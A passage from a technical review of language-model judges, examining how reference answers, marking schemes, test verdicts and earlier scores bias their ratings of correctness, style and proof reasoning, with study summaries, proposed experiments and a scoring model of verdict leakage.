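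The judge erred by marking correct sentences as wrong. Suppose an article reports that a fire injured four people and closed a road, and the reference summary mentions only the injuries. If a candidate summary mentions the road closure, the judge flags it because it isn't in the reference, even though the article supports it. The researchers suspect that the judge made little use of the article because comparing two short texts is easier than searching a long one for the right passage, but they did not test this.

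Two repeat runs gave 0.619 and 0.627 for the article and reference together, so the drop is not a fluke of one run. But it comes from a single dataset and a single judge that is no longer strong. The researchers also ran the judge three times on each summary and counted a complaint if it appeared in any run, which inflates all the false alarm rates. The prompts differed only in the material they contained. A prompt that presented the reference as one acceptable summary among many might do better, while one like Shi and colleagues', which discouraged content beyond the reference, would probably do worse.

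The three authors work at a company called Hosho. They recorded their predictions before running the experiments, but in a private repository that outsiders couldn't check. Of the 81 predictions they tested, 32 met the standard they had set. Both predictions about reference summaries met it, but the authors predicted the result for the reference and article together when they already knew how the judge performed with the reference alone.

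On questions with one correct answer, the same judge benefited from a reference. On 500 pairs of correct and incorrect answers, its balanced accuracy was 0.645 when it was given only the question and the answer, 0.852 when it was also given a passage containing the relevant facts, and 0.919 when it was given the reference answer instead of the passage. Part of the reference's advantage over the passage arises because a correct answer to such a question repeats the reference almost word for word. The researchers consider the share of wrong answers caught a fairer comparison. The judge caught 88.2% of them with the reference, only slightly more than the 85.0% it caught with the passage.

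A judge without a reference may also make up its own. When the researchers removed the question from the prompt and showed the judge only the answer, balanced accuracy rose by 0.145, and the share of correct answers that the judge flagged fell from 54% to 20%. The researchers think that seeing the question led the judge to form its own answer and reject others that differed from it. This explanation is only plausible, because the two prompts also differed in wording. If it's right, hiding the reference doesn't stop a judge from comparing answers with one it has in mind.

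All these ratings measure factual accuracy, so they are not direct evidence about clarity or style. They do show that a reference can make even correctness ratings worse when many answers are acceptable.

### Rewarding resemblance

*Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing ratings of quality. Its benchmark, ComplexEval, tests whether references and rubrics make judges easier to fool. The first part has 1,056 pairs of answers, and the better answer in each pair is known. The pairs cover 12 kinds of task, from coding to open questions. A language model wrote a reference for each task. Another model, instructed to preserve the meaning, then altered the worse answer in each pair to emphasise features that the reference might lead a judge to favour.

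References raised the average accuracy of six judges from 69.7% to 72.7% on the original pairs, but lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0% on pairs altered to exploit the reference. Rubrics raised accuracy by about one point on the original pairs and lowered it by about one point on pairs altered to exploit the rubric. Even when the judges saw no reference, they were about eight points less accurate on the pairs altered to exploit it than on the originals. Most of the drop therefore came from making a bad answer more attractive in general, and showing the reference added a little to it.

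The second part includes creative writing, where five judges scored stories with a rubric and a reference story. An alteration counted as successful if it raised a story's score by at least half a point:

| What the alteration exploited | Stories whose score rose by half a point or more |
|---|---|
| Nothing (unaltered stories) | 4% to 19%, depending on the judge |
| Similar format to the reference | 12% to 28% |
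| Similar approach to the reference | 19% to 53% |
| Halo effect between rubric criteria | 19% to 38% |

This is the best evidence that a reference can distort a rating of quality, but it has two weaknesses. A story that borrows from a good story may really be better, so some of the higher scores could be deserved. The rates also compare altered stories with unaltered ones, not a judge that has the reference with one that doesn't, so they can't show how much the reference contributed. The rates are consistent with *RevisEval*, which found that fixed references made judges' ratings of stories worse.

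Li and colleagues also show that judges reward similarity to the reference. When answers are ranked, this has almost the same effect as penalising difference. If answer B, which is laid out much like the reference, scores higher for the resemblance, C falls behind even if its own score doesn't change.

To reduce the halo effect, the researchers suggest scoring each criterion separately. In a test on role-playing dialogues with up to 20 planted faults, judges that rated all the criteria together never found more than about 15. Judges that rated one criterion at a time had no such limit, but they reported one or two faults even in dialogues that had none.

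### When the judge disagrees with the reference

Judges can also pay too little attention to a reference. *Judging Against the Reference* tested thirteen judges on four sets of factual questions. The researchers replaced each correct reference with a wrong one, such as "Paris" for a question about a footballer, and told the judges to grade by the reference provided. An answer of "Paris" should then have passed, but many judges failed it.

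When the replacement was of the right type, such as one person's name for another's, GPT-4o's accuracy on one question set fell from 96.5% to 59.3%. The drop nearly disappeared when the replacement matched the judge's own knowledge, so the judges could follow the instructions but favored that knowledge over the reference. The drop was larger when the replacement was a famous person and smaller on questions about fast-changing facts. The smaller drop is reassuring because a judge's knowledge is most likely to be out of date on those questions.

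Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step usually made the problem worse, and firmer instructions reduced it without removing it. Larger models of the same kind did no better, but newer reasoning models did much better. On the same question set, GPT-5 fell only from 98.4% to 95.7%, and Qwen-3-30B lost 28.9 points in its ordinary version but 7.2 in the version trained to reason. These results are more encouraging than the researchers' conclusion that greater capability doesn't solve the problem.

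Judges in *No Free Labels* rejected correct answers when they followed false references, so it isn't obvious that a judge should follow one. But for qualitative criteria, there may be no fact that settles whether the reference is right. A team might use a reference to convey its own conventions, such as not importing a library for something a function can do in four lines. By that standard, the reference is better than C. A judge that has learned to prefer library calls might ignore the convention, as GPT-4o ignored "Paris", but that experiment covered only factual questions, so it can't show whether the judge would.

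### Grading mathematical proofs

Grading proofs is the closest test of whether a reference improves ratings of reasoning. Many proofs have no final answer to check, so the grade depends on whether each step follows, and most theorems have more than one valid proof. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) collected 435 proofs that three language models had written for 145 competition problems. Experts graded them from 0 to 7. Six judges then graded the same proofs with a reference solution, a marking scheme, both or neither. The marking scheme, which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote from the reference solutions, lists the steps that earn points in each problem.

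The table gives the average distance between the judge's grade and the experts', in points:

| Judge | Neither | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

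The reference solution helped every judge, so its benefit extends to long arguments that can take several valid forms. Without any help, o3 scored weak proofs 1.7 points too high on average. The reference did more than make judges stricter, since o3 also graded strong proofs 0.8 points higher when it had the reference and marking scheme. Ma and colleagues conclude that a judge without this material can't tell how much progress a proof makes towards a solution.

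The marking scheme helped more, and rubrics written from references had a similar advantage in Gunjal and colleagues' medical experiments. The scheme helped partly because the experts had used the same one. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a different scheme for the same problems, its grades moved further from the experts'.

Adding the reference to the marking scheme improved only o3's grading. The other five judges did slightly worse, though several of the differences are within the margin of error. All six became more generous, by 0.3 to 0.8 points on average, whereas the reference made the judge of the news summaries harsher. One possible reason is that a flawed proof often follows the same outline as the reference, and so looks more complete beside it. When Ma and colleagues reviewed the final system's worst errors by hand, they found that it gave too much credit to proofs that mirrored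 the structure of the marking scheme, even when their central claims were false.

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme version of this in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*. They planted errors in correct solutions to six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, producing 48 candidate proofs, and had experts grade them. Language-model judges then graded each proof with both a reference solution and a marking scheme, or with neither. The extra material helped on average. It reduced the average error of DeepSeek-V4-Flash in reasoning mode from 2.25 points to 1.33.

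Qwen3-8B, GPT-5 Mini and Kimi-K2.5 graded more accurately without the material. The detailed results show the same for a fourth judge, Qwen3.5-27B, whose average error rose from 1.69 points to 2.19 when it received the material. The worst case was a proof that the experts had given 0 out of 7. Kimi-K2.5 graded it 16 times without the material, listed fundamental mistakes, and gave it 0.69 on average. With the material, Kimi-K2.5 gave the proof full marks all 16 times.

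Ospanov and colleagues blame the marking scheme more than the reference. A judge with a marking scheme tends to check one item at a time, for example whether the proof uses Hall's theorem (a standard result about matching). A flawed proof can earn those points by mentioning the theorem in the right place, even if an earlier mistake has made that step worthless. Scoring items separately may reduce the halo effect in ratings of style, but the steps of a proof depend on one another, and a judge that ignores this will overrate a broken argument.

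The experiment changed the reference and the scheme together, so we can't tell which did the harm. Surface matching was also likely to fail in this experiment, because the candidates were reference solutions with errors added, and even the worst of them looked much like the correct proof.

### Valid proofs by another route

A reference may lead a grader to penalise a valid proof that takes a different approach, and many designers address this in the grading instructions. *QEDBENCH* (2026), which covers university-level mathematics, told its 48 human experts to give full credit to any logically complete proof, even if it differed from the reference. A grading prompt in *QED-Nano* (2026) describes the reference as an anchor "for sufficiency, not exclusivity". The prompt in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) tells the judge to match the steps of a different but valid method to equivalent items in the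 marking scheme.

Ma and colleagues tested whether such instructions help. They gave three judges the reference and marking scheme with either a flexible prompt, which allowed valid alternatives, or a strict one, which penalised any departure from the scheme:

| Judge | Average error, flexible | Average error, strict | Ranking agreement, flexible | Ranking agreement, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
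| o3 | 0.96 | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 1.37 | 1.27 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.34 | 1.23 | 0.53 | 0.48 |

The ranking columns measure how closely the judge's ranking of each problem's three proofs matches the experts' (Kendall's tau, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). Ma and colleagues recommend the strict prompt for weaker judges because it lowers their average error, but it made the ranking worse for all three judges. Most of the proofs were poor, and a weak judge tends to overrate poor proofs, so almost any instruction that lowers its grades will reduce its average error. The few valid proofs that took a different route from the reference could lose several points each without changing the average error much. An evaluator who uses the grades to pick the best of several proofs should probably prefer the flexible prompt, even for a weaker judge.

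Another solution is to give the grader a reference that takes a similar approach to the proof. *RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) collected many solutions to each problem from an online forum and had a model group them by approach. The grader then compared each proof with the most similar group. On 90 difficult problems, this reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error from 1.76 points to 1.58 on the seven-point scale. Deriving a marking scheme from the matched solutions reduced it further, to between 1.19 and 1.36 depending on the design. On a second set of proofs, the matched reference alone barely helped (2.32 to 2.27), while the best marking scheme reduced the error to 1.26.

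Mahdavi and colleagues didn't compare the matched reference with a fixed one, so it is unclear how much the matching contributed. Neither their averages nor those of Ma and colleagues separate valid proofs that resemble a reference from valid proofs that don't, so the size of the penalty for an unusual proof is unknown. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) also built a grader that uses a reference solution, but relied on human experts for its main results.

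Proof grades also cover only part of what people mean by good reasoning. Ma and colleagues assessed correctness alone and left readability, clarity and elegance to future work. *Beyond Benchmarks* prompts its judge not to comment on the writing. The results support giving a judge a reference, and preferably a marking scheme, to assess whether an argument is sound, but they don't show that either would help it assess whether the argument is easy to follow.

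### A test on equally correct answers

To settle the dispute, researchers would need to report a judge's accuracy on each criterion separately, with and without a reference, on answers that are all equally correct. For `median`, they could use A, C, a repaired version of B that calls `sorted(values)`, and many others that pass thorough tests. Experts who hadn't seen the reference would rate each answer's readability, documentation and ease of maintenance. The judge would then rate the same answers, one criterion per call. If the judge agreed better with the experts after seeing the reference, catching mistakes could not explain the improvement, because none of the answers would contain an error.

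The answers should also vary in how closely they resemble the reference, but experts should rate the similar and dissimilar ones about equally. If showing the judge the reference lowers its ratings of C but not of the repaired B, the judge is penalising C for differing from the reference.

As another check, the researchers could change the reference, using A, which is correct but clumsy, in one condition and the repaired B in another. Suppose the judge rates C's readability at 9 with no reference. If the rating stays at 9 with either reference, the reference has no effect on readability ratings. If it falls to 6 when A is the reference, the judge is rewarding resemblance to the reference, since A is much harder to read than C. A reference would be useful for rating readability if the repaired B brought the judge's ratings closer to the experts' across the whole set, including answers that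 look nothing like B.

The same design would work for reasoning. Researchers could collect solutions that reach the same correct final answer, some by sound arguments and some by invalid ones, so that an exact-match check passes them all. They would report soundness and clarity separately, and break out the results for sound solutions that use unusual methods. The judging would be cheap, since rating 200 answers on three criteria under three conditions takes 1,800 calls. Most of the cost would be in the expert ratings, which an evaluator needs anyway to know whether the judge's ratings of style are useful.

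## Do verdicts change ratings of style and reasoning?

A test verdict gives a judge no information about an answer's names or layout beyond what is in the code. If seeing "FAIL" lowers the judge's readability rating anyway, the verdict has biased the rating. Advocates of blind judging expect this bias, while advocates of disclosure trust a good judge to rate readability separately from correctness. A pipeline's ordinary records can't settle the disagreement, because passing answers may get better style ratings even from a judge that ignores the verdict.

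### Leakage and honest correlation

Leakage is a causal effect. Let r(a, pass) be the rating a judge gives answer a when the prompt reports a pass, and r(a, fail) the rating when it reports a failure:

leakage = average of r(a, pass) − r(a, fail)

Both terms refer to the same answer, so apart from random variation only the verdict can account for the difference. The records contain a different quantity, the average rating of answers that passed minus the average rating of answers that failed. A programmer who takes care over empty lists often takes care over names too, so this gap can be large without any leakage. Suppose the readability ratings look like this:

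| Judge | Answers that passed | Answers that failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 7.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Shown the true verdict | 7.3 | 5.8 | 1.5 |

Of the 1.5 points in the second row, 0.8 appear even without the verdict, as the first row shows. The other 0.7 is the leakage, provided that the verdict has the same effect on both groups of answers.

Some of the 0.8 may not reflect quality either, because a blind judge's guess about correctness can also affect its rating. In the model r = q + λc, c is the probability the judge assigns to the code being correct. A judge that fully accepts the verdict sets c to 1 after a pass and 0 after a failure, so the leakage equals λ.

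A verdict should never change a judge's readability rating, but it may be right to change a rating of reasoning. If a maths solution ends in the wrong answer, and the answer key is right, at least one step must be wrong. A judge that had found no fault should look again, or at least lower its soundness rating. A correct final answer is weaker evidence, because a bad argument can reach it by luck. A judge should therefore lower its soundness rating a good deal after a failure and raise it only slightly after a pass.

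### Halo effect and outcome bias

Psychologists have studied two human errors that resemble leakage. Edward Thorndike described the halo effect in 1920. He found that when superiors rated people on separate qualities, such as intelligence and physique, the ratings were too closely correlated to be believable. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described outcome bias in 1988. Their subjects rated the thinking behind a medical decision or a gamble as better when the outcome was good, even though the decision-maker had known the same facts either way.

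A judge that marks down the names in B's code because B failed a test shows a halo effect. Outcome bias is more relevant to ratings of reasoning, and it requires that the outcome depend partly on luck. For example, a repair may fail only because the tests import a function name that the task never mentioned, as in OpenAI's audit. A judge that then rates the programmer's reasoning as poor penalizes the programmer for the test author's mistake.

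Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured the halo effect in 12 judges that scored 977 Portuguese school essays on five competencies, with all five scored in one call. The raw scores for different competencies correlated at 0.48 to 0.79. Much of that correlation reflects real ability, since good writers tend to be good at several things. Sunkavalli therefore fitted a statistical model that predicts each score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the competency. Subtracting these predictions from the scores leaves residuals, and the halo measure is the average correlation between the residuals for different competencies. It averaged 0.264 across the judges and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

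At first this looked worse than human marking. By the same measure, trained people scored close to zero on one set of English essays and 0.26 on another. But the languages and marking schemes differed, so Sunkavalli had the judges score the English essays on the same traits as the people and analysed everyone together:

| Essay set | Judges, median | Judges, range | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
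| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge showed more halo than the human rater who showed the most. The two human raters' halo figures rose sharply from the first analysis to the second although their marks hadn't changed, so the measure depends heavily on who else is in the analysis. Sunkavalli considers the comparison with humans unresolved. The audit does support the more modest finding that a judge's scores for different qualities are related for some reason besides the quality of the essay.

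### Rating criteria together or one at a time

If a judge's impression of one quality spreads to the others, scoring each quality in a separate call should help. In Sunkavalli's audit, the median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16 when six inexpensive judges scored each competency in its own call, and five of the six judges improved. Sunkavalli added this test after the planned analysis, but it is a direct comparison on the same essays.

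*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a related problem with yes-or-no checklists and short scales. The researchers had models assess each criterion alone and then all the criteria together. On HealthBench's medical conversations, Qwen3-32B's two sets of decisions matched completely for only 36% of the samples. That figure is low partly because every criterion has to match. The decisions matched on 88.7% of individual criteria, and if disagreements were independent, ten criteria at that rate would all match only about 30% of the time. Random variation can't explain the disagreements, because the models repeated at least 98% of their decisions when only the random seed changed.

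Disagreement between the two methods doesn't show which one is right. The researchers treat the separate decisions as the standard and train models to reproduce them when rating everything together. This training raised complete matches from 22% to 59% for Qwen3-8B on a set of scientific questions, but it had no effect for Qwen3-32B on HealthBench.

Whether a judge rates criteria separately or together may also matter less for the accuracy of its ratings than for their independence. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three inexpensive LLM judges with decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text, on nine sets of human-rated material. Its main conclusions about accuracy, cost and shared errors were the same whether the LLM judges read one criterion at a time or the whole rubric. Those conclusions don't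 concern the halo effect, though, and a judge's ratings can become more independent without becoming more accurate overall. Separate rating also takes more calls and, as Li and colleagues found, can lead judges to report faults that aren't there.

Using a separate call for each rating stops the judge's correctness rating from influencing its readability rating. But if every prompt includes "Tests: FAIL", that verdict can still influence each rating directly.

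### A previous score in the prompt

Kapetanovic and colleagues ran the largest experiment on showing a judge somebody else's assessment, in this case an earlier score. They took 20 texts of fairly good quality, five each from summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions. Eight models rated every text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance. In one condition the prompt contained no history, in another it described the text as a revision, and in a third it also gave an attempt number and a previous score. The researchers had drawn that score at random from values below 4, so it contained no information about the text, but nothing in the prompt indicated this.

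With 100 calls for each combination of model, text, condition and temperature setting, the study made 192,000 calls, of which 185,271 gave a usable score. The table compares the third condition with the first:

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in share accepted, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −3.1 |
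| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | +4.2 |

Scores fell for every judge, and only the last fall is within the margin of error. The size of the effect did not vary predictably with model size. It did differ by type of text, with an average fall of about 0.3 points for summaries, stories and factual answers but only 0.05 for code review. Since the dispute here is largely about code, the overall result should be applied with caution, although five texts are too few to establish that ratings of code are unaffected.

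Whether GPT-4.1 saw a previous score sometimes affected its rating more than the value of that score did. It gave one creative-writing text an average of 5.00 when it saw no previous score and 4.36 when it saw one, and its rating was nearly the same whether the previous score was 1.0 or 3.9. But its rating of a summary rose by about 0.27 for each additional point in the previous score. If test verdicts affect style ratings the way previous scores affected ratings of the creative-writing text, a program that fails one test in fifty might lose as many style points as one that fails them all.

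Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two remedies on that summary. With the standard prompt, the previous score lowered GPT-4.1's rating by 0.43 points. The drop was 0.63 points when the judge had to analyse each criterion step by step, and 0.46 when the prompt warned it to disregard the history. The warning stopped the size of the previous score from affecting the rating, but the overall drop remained.

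The warning worked better in a second experiment, which is closer to a pass/fail verdict because the judge saw a label instead of a number. GPT-4.1 classified marketing messages as compliant, drifting from their stated purpose, or prohibited. When the researchers added a randomly chosen wrong label as the earlier result, accuracy on 219 messages fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, it was 74.4% whether or not the wrong label was there. On another 222 messages, all of which an older classifier had got wrong, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% without seeing the old label and 11.3% after seeing it. This supports the argument that a blind judge is more likely to catch the program's mistakes.

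This is good evidence that context affects judges' ratings, but it doesn't measure leakage. An earlier grader's low score rates the same thing the judge is rating, so it is some evidence that the judge has missed a fault. A failed test measures something else and gives the judge no reason to rate B's names lower, so leakage into readability should be smaller than the effect of an earlier score. On the other hand, a test result has more authority than another grader's opinion, and failing code may look worse to a judge that has been told it fails. The experiment also used only low scores, so it can't show whether favorable information raises a rating, and the added attempt number may have contributed to the drop.

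### Labels on code that is right or wrong

In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) tested whether a short note in the prompt affects which of two code answers a judge picks as better. They used 5,352 pairs from a benchmark. In each pair, one answer had passed the benchmark's check and the other had failed it, but the judge never saw these verdicts. The note always favoured the first answer, and the code stayed the same. One note described the first answer as "a refined revision edited for clarity and correctness" and the second as the unrefined draft. Others described the first answer's tone, length or popularity.

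These are the accuracies of Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, on two of the three tasks:

| Note about the first answer | Writing code: first is correct | Writing code: second is correct | Repairing code: first is correct | Repairing code: second is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 79.8% |
| It is a refined revision | 76.7% | 65.5% | 84.0% | 67.5% |
| It has a confident tone | 76.4% | 66.9% | 83.6% | 73.8% |
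| 90% of developers preferred its style | 61.3% | 76.0% | 69.8% | 84.3% |
| It is long and detailed | 57.6% | 80.2% | 69.2% | 81.3% |

The "refined" note raised accuracy when it pointed to the correct answer and lowered it when it pointed to the wrong one. On code-writing tasks, these effects nearly cancelled out, so average accuracy was about 71% with or without the note. But the judge chose the first answer about 46% of the time without the note and 56% with it, a ten-point change that overall accuracy doesn't show.

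The effect was largest on the hardest repair problems, where the same note raised the judge's accuracy from 43% to 62% when the first answer was correct and lowered it from 55% to 37% when the second was. The judge may be just as easily swayed on hard questions of style, such as whether one of two decent functions is slightly clearer.

The last two rows of the table show the opposite effect. The judge became less likely to choose the first answer when told that it was popular or long. Showing the judge a verdict could also shift its ratings in an unexpected direction, for example if it looked harder for faults in code that had passed. A study that tested for a shift in only one direction could miss the effect.

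The notes mostly describe presentation, and the judge was deciding which code was correct, so here the influence runs in the opposite direction, from apparent quality to correctness. The prompt already told the judge to write its own answer first, but this evidently didn't protect it. However, the general-purpose Qwen judge gave its decision in the required format for only about 44% of the inputs. If the notes changed which pairs it answered in that format, that could explain some of the differences in the table. A stronger GPT judge was also affected, and its accuracy at choosing between unit tests fell from 77.5% to 62.5% after a note that the correct answer contained rich formatting and trivia.

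Recent language-model judges largely resist claims about popularity. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) told seven language-model judges and eight decision models that most people preferred the worse of two answers. None of the five language models from 2026 met the study's criterion for bias, which is at least five more wrong reactions per hundred prompts than expected by chance. In one reply, Claude Sonnet 5.5 noted the claim that 90% of people preferred the other answer and explained that popularity doesn't measure accuracy. Five of the eight decision models met the criterion, including two built on Qwen3.8-27B, which did not meet it as an ordinary judge. An emotional tone still swayed the 2026 language models, at least as much as it swayed the two from 2024.

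A judge can dismiss a claim about popularity as irrelevant, but a test result is relevant to whether the code works, so the judge has to recognise that it is irrelevant to the particular criterion being rated. That distinction is harder to make, so resistance to majority claims is encouraging but not conclusive evidence that judges would also ignore test results.

### Bad reasoning behind a right answer

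A correct result may lead a judge to overlook bad reasoning. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this fallacy oversight in *Justice or Prejudice?* and include it in CALM, a set of tests for twelve biases. They took 500 pairs of answers to maths and science questions and had GPT-4-Turbo corrupt the reasoning in one answer from each pair while keeping its conclusion. Six judges made the same choice between the two answers as before the change 91.7% to 98.5% of the time.

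Whether these rates are good or bad depends on which answer the researchers corrupted. In the example Ye and colleagues print, the flawed reasoning is in the answer the judge should reject. One answer says that 3.8 is greater than 3.11 because 0.8 is greater than 0.11, and the other says so because 3.8 has fewer digits. A judge that rejected the second answer both before and after it was corrupted would be sensible. A stable choice is an error only if the corrupted answer was originally the better one.

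Lukassen and colleagues removed this ambiguity when they repeated the test in October 2026. They reused CALM's corrupted answers, each a rewrite of the better answer in its pair, so the judge should switch its preference to the other answer. Both answers still reached the right result. For the typical decision model, the probability of preferring the corrupted answer fell by 0.83, which is most of the available range. These models write no explanation, but they still penalized bad arguments that reached the right conclusion.

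The corrupted arguments were easy to spot, though. The instructions asked for reasoning as convoluted and incorrect as possible, and one result uses unicorn horns and the riddle of the Sphinx to work out the price of a magazine before reaching the correct answer. A judge could reject this for its style alone. Real mistakes are more like a missing case or a theorem applied where its conditions don't hold, and judges have done worse at catching those. Kimi-K2.5 gave full marks to a worthless Olympiad proof once it had a reference solution and marking scheme to compare it with.

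Neither study told the judges that the final answer was correct, so they had to work that out or infer it from the agreement between the two answers. An explicit "Answer: CORRECT" might make a judge less inclined to check the steps, but we can't tell from these studies by how much.

### An experiment that changes only the verdict

None of these experiments isolates leakage, because none changes only the displayed test result. A simple experiment could do so by having the judge rate the same answer for readability in two separate calls, once with "Tests: PASS" and once with "Tests: FAIL". Researchers would then average the differences over many answers.

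The simplest way to assign the labels is at random, but many of them would then be false, and a capable judge might notice that code labelled "PASS" can't work. A better source is answers that pass one set of tests and fail a longer one. Answer B passes the first four `median` tests and fails the fifth, so either label can be true, depending on which tests the researchers run. The prompts for B could contain these additions:

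| Condition | What the prompt adds |
|---|---|
| Blind | Nothing |
| Neutral line | "Tests: completed" |
| Pass | "Tests: PASS", from the first four tests |
| Fail | "Tests: FAIL", from all five |
| Output, four tests | Each input list and the value returned, with no expected values or verdicts |
| Output, five tests | Also "list before the call: [3, 1, 2]; list after the call: [1, 2, 3]" |

The neutral line is there because any added sentence can change a judgment. When Lukassen and colleagues gave judges a note about the identity of an answer's author, the decision models changed their choices no more than when the note just said "software engineer". Comparing the ratings under each verdict with those under the neutral line would also show whether a failure lowers ratings more than a pass raises them.

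The two output conditions test whether a judge can use evidence of a fault without a verdict. Ratings of readability and naming should be the same in both, but the documentation rating should fall when the output reveals B's undocumented reordering of the list. If "FAIL" lowers the readability rating and the output doesn't, evaluators could show the output and leave out the verdict. Researchers should also include a correctness rating as a check, because if even that rating doesn't change, the judge has probably ignored the added line.

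The number of answers needed comes from the usual formula for paired comparisons:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² σ² / δ²

Here δ is the smallest leakage worth detecting, σ is the standard deviation of the differences between paired ratings, and z₁ and z₂ depend on the accepted risks of a false alarm and a missed effect. For example, δ might be 0.3 points on a ten-point scale. If repeated ratings of one answer have a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two ratings has a variance of 2. Adding an assumed 0.25 for leakage that varies from answer to answer gives σ² = 2.25.

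Splitting a 5% overall risk of a false alarm across three criteria gives about 1.7% for each, so z₁ is 2.39. For a 90% chance of detecting the effect, z₂ is 1.28. The required sample is (z₁ + z₂)² × 2.25 / 0.09 = 13.5 × 2.25 / 0.09, or 338 answers. If the true leakage were zero, the ordinary 95% margin of error would be about 0.16 points either way, small enough to rule out a serious problem.

Answers to the same task tend to be similar, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated answers. With four answers per task and a correlation of 0.1 between their differences, the researchers would need 30% more answers, or 440 in total. Rating each one under six conditions on three criteria would take 7,920 calls. Testing whether "FAIL" leaks into the ratings more than the output does would take about twice as many answers, because that comparison involves four noisy ratings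 instead of two.

Repeated calls can replace some of the answers, but not all. If the judge rated each version four times, the variance would fall to 0.75 and 113 unrelated answers would be enough. The benefit of further calls shrinks quickly, as Kapetanovic and colleagues' study shows. They made 8,000 calls per condition with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but on only 20 texts, and the margin of error still spanned drops of 0.25 to 1.14 points.

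The researchers should shuffle the order of the calls so that a change to the model halfway through doesn't affect one condition more than another. In Sunkavalli's audit, an update from one Claude Sonnet version to the next lowered essay scores by 133 points out of 1,000. They should also test several judges and report each one separately. Rao and Callison-Burch found that judges from different companies tend to make the same mistakes, so averaging three judges could leave almost as much leakage as using any one of them.

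Testing the effect on ratings of reasoning requires a different set of answers, because a verdict can be a legitimate reason to change a rating for soundness. In the informative cases, the true verdict and the reasoning disagree, either because an invalid argument reaches the right answer or because a sound solution fails an overly strict check. Experts who hadn't seen the verdicts would confirm which arguments are valid, and the judge would rate each solution's soundness with and without the true verdict. If "CORRECT" raises its ratings of the invalid arguments, or "INCORRECT" lowers its ratings of the sound ones, the verdict is making the judge worse at assessing reasoning. The researchers would also need ordinary cases, where the verdict and the reasoning agree, to find out how often the same information helps.

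## Is correctness counted twice, and can the scoring rule prevent it?

If the program's verdict influences the judge's readability rating, a hybrid score counts correctness twice. The evaluator sets the verdict's direct weight, but how much more it adds depends on how much it affects the judge's rating. Some scoring rules limit or cancel this effect without any change to the judge.

### A weight nobody chose

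Let C be 1 for an answer that passes and 0 for one that fails, and let q be the quality the judge is meant to measure, on a scale from 0 to 1. A judge that sees the verdict and leaks gives the rating

J = (1 − k)q + kC

Here k is the leakage. It does the job of λ in the earlier model, but this version keeps ratings between 0 and 1. The hybrid score is

S = wC + (1 − w)J

where w is the weight the evaluator gives the verdict. Substituting for J gives

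S = [w + (1 − w)k]C + (1 − w)(1 − k)q

The two weights still add up to 1, but correctness has gained (1 − w)k at the expense of quality.

Take an evaluator who cares mostly about readability and sets w at 0.3. Answer A passes with a quality of 0.3, answer B fails with a quality of 0.9, and k is 0.4:

| Judge | A's rating | B's rating | A's score | B's score | Weight on correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
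| Blind, with no leakage | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Shown the verdict | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.706 | 0.378 | 0.58 |

The ranking flips, and correctness now has more weight than readability. A leak of 0.4 is large, equal to four points on a ten-point scale, and no experiment has measured the actual leak from test verdicts. But A overtakes B once k exceeds about 0.11, or just over one point out of ten.

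Stated weights can mislead even without leakage. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that equally weighted criteria can contribute unequally to a reward because the judge separates good from bad answers more widely on some criteria than on others. A pass/fail verdict always uses the full range from 0 to 1. If the judge rates the readability of nearly every answer between 0.6 and 0.9, a difference across that whole range moves the score by 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, while a pass adds 0.30. Correctness would then outweigh readability despite its smaller weight.

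### When the judge has to guess

If a blind judge guesses whether the code works, its guess takes the place of C in the formula for J. Suppose the guess is right 80% of the time, for passing and failing answers alike. A pass then raises the average guess by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the average weight on correctness is

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.47

This weight lies between the 0.30 the evaluator chose and the 0.58 with an informed judge. The rest of the leak becomes noise, because each wrong guess lowers a passing answer's score by 0.28 or raises a failing answer's score by 0.28, compared with a right guess. A judge that guessed at random would add noise but, on average, no weight to correctness.

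If the judge assumes that clumsy A is broken and tidy B is correct, A scores 0.43 and B scores 0.66, so B's lead grows from 0.12 to 0.23. If it guesses both correctly, the scores are the same as if it had seen the verdicts.

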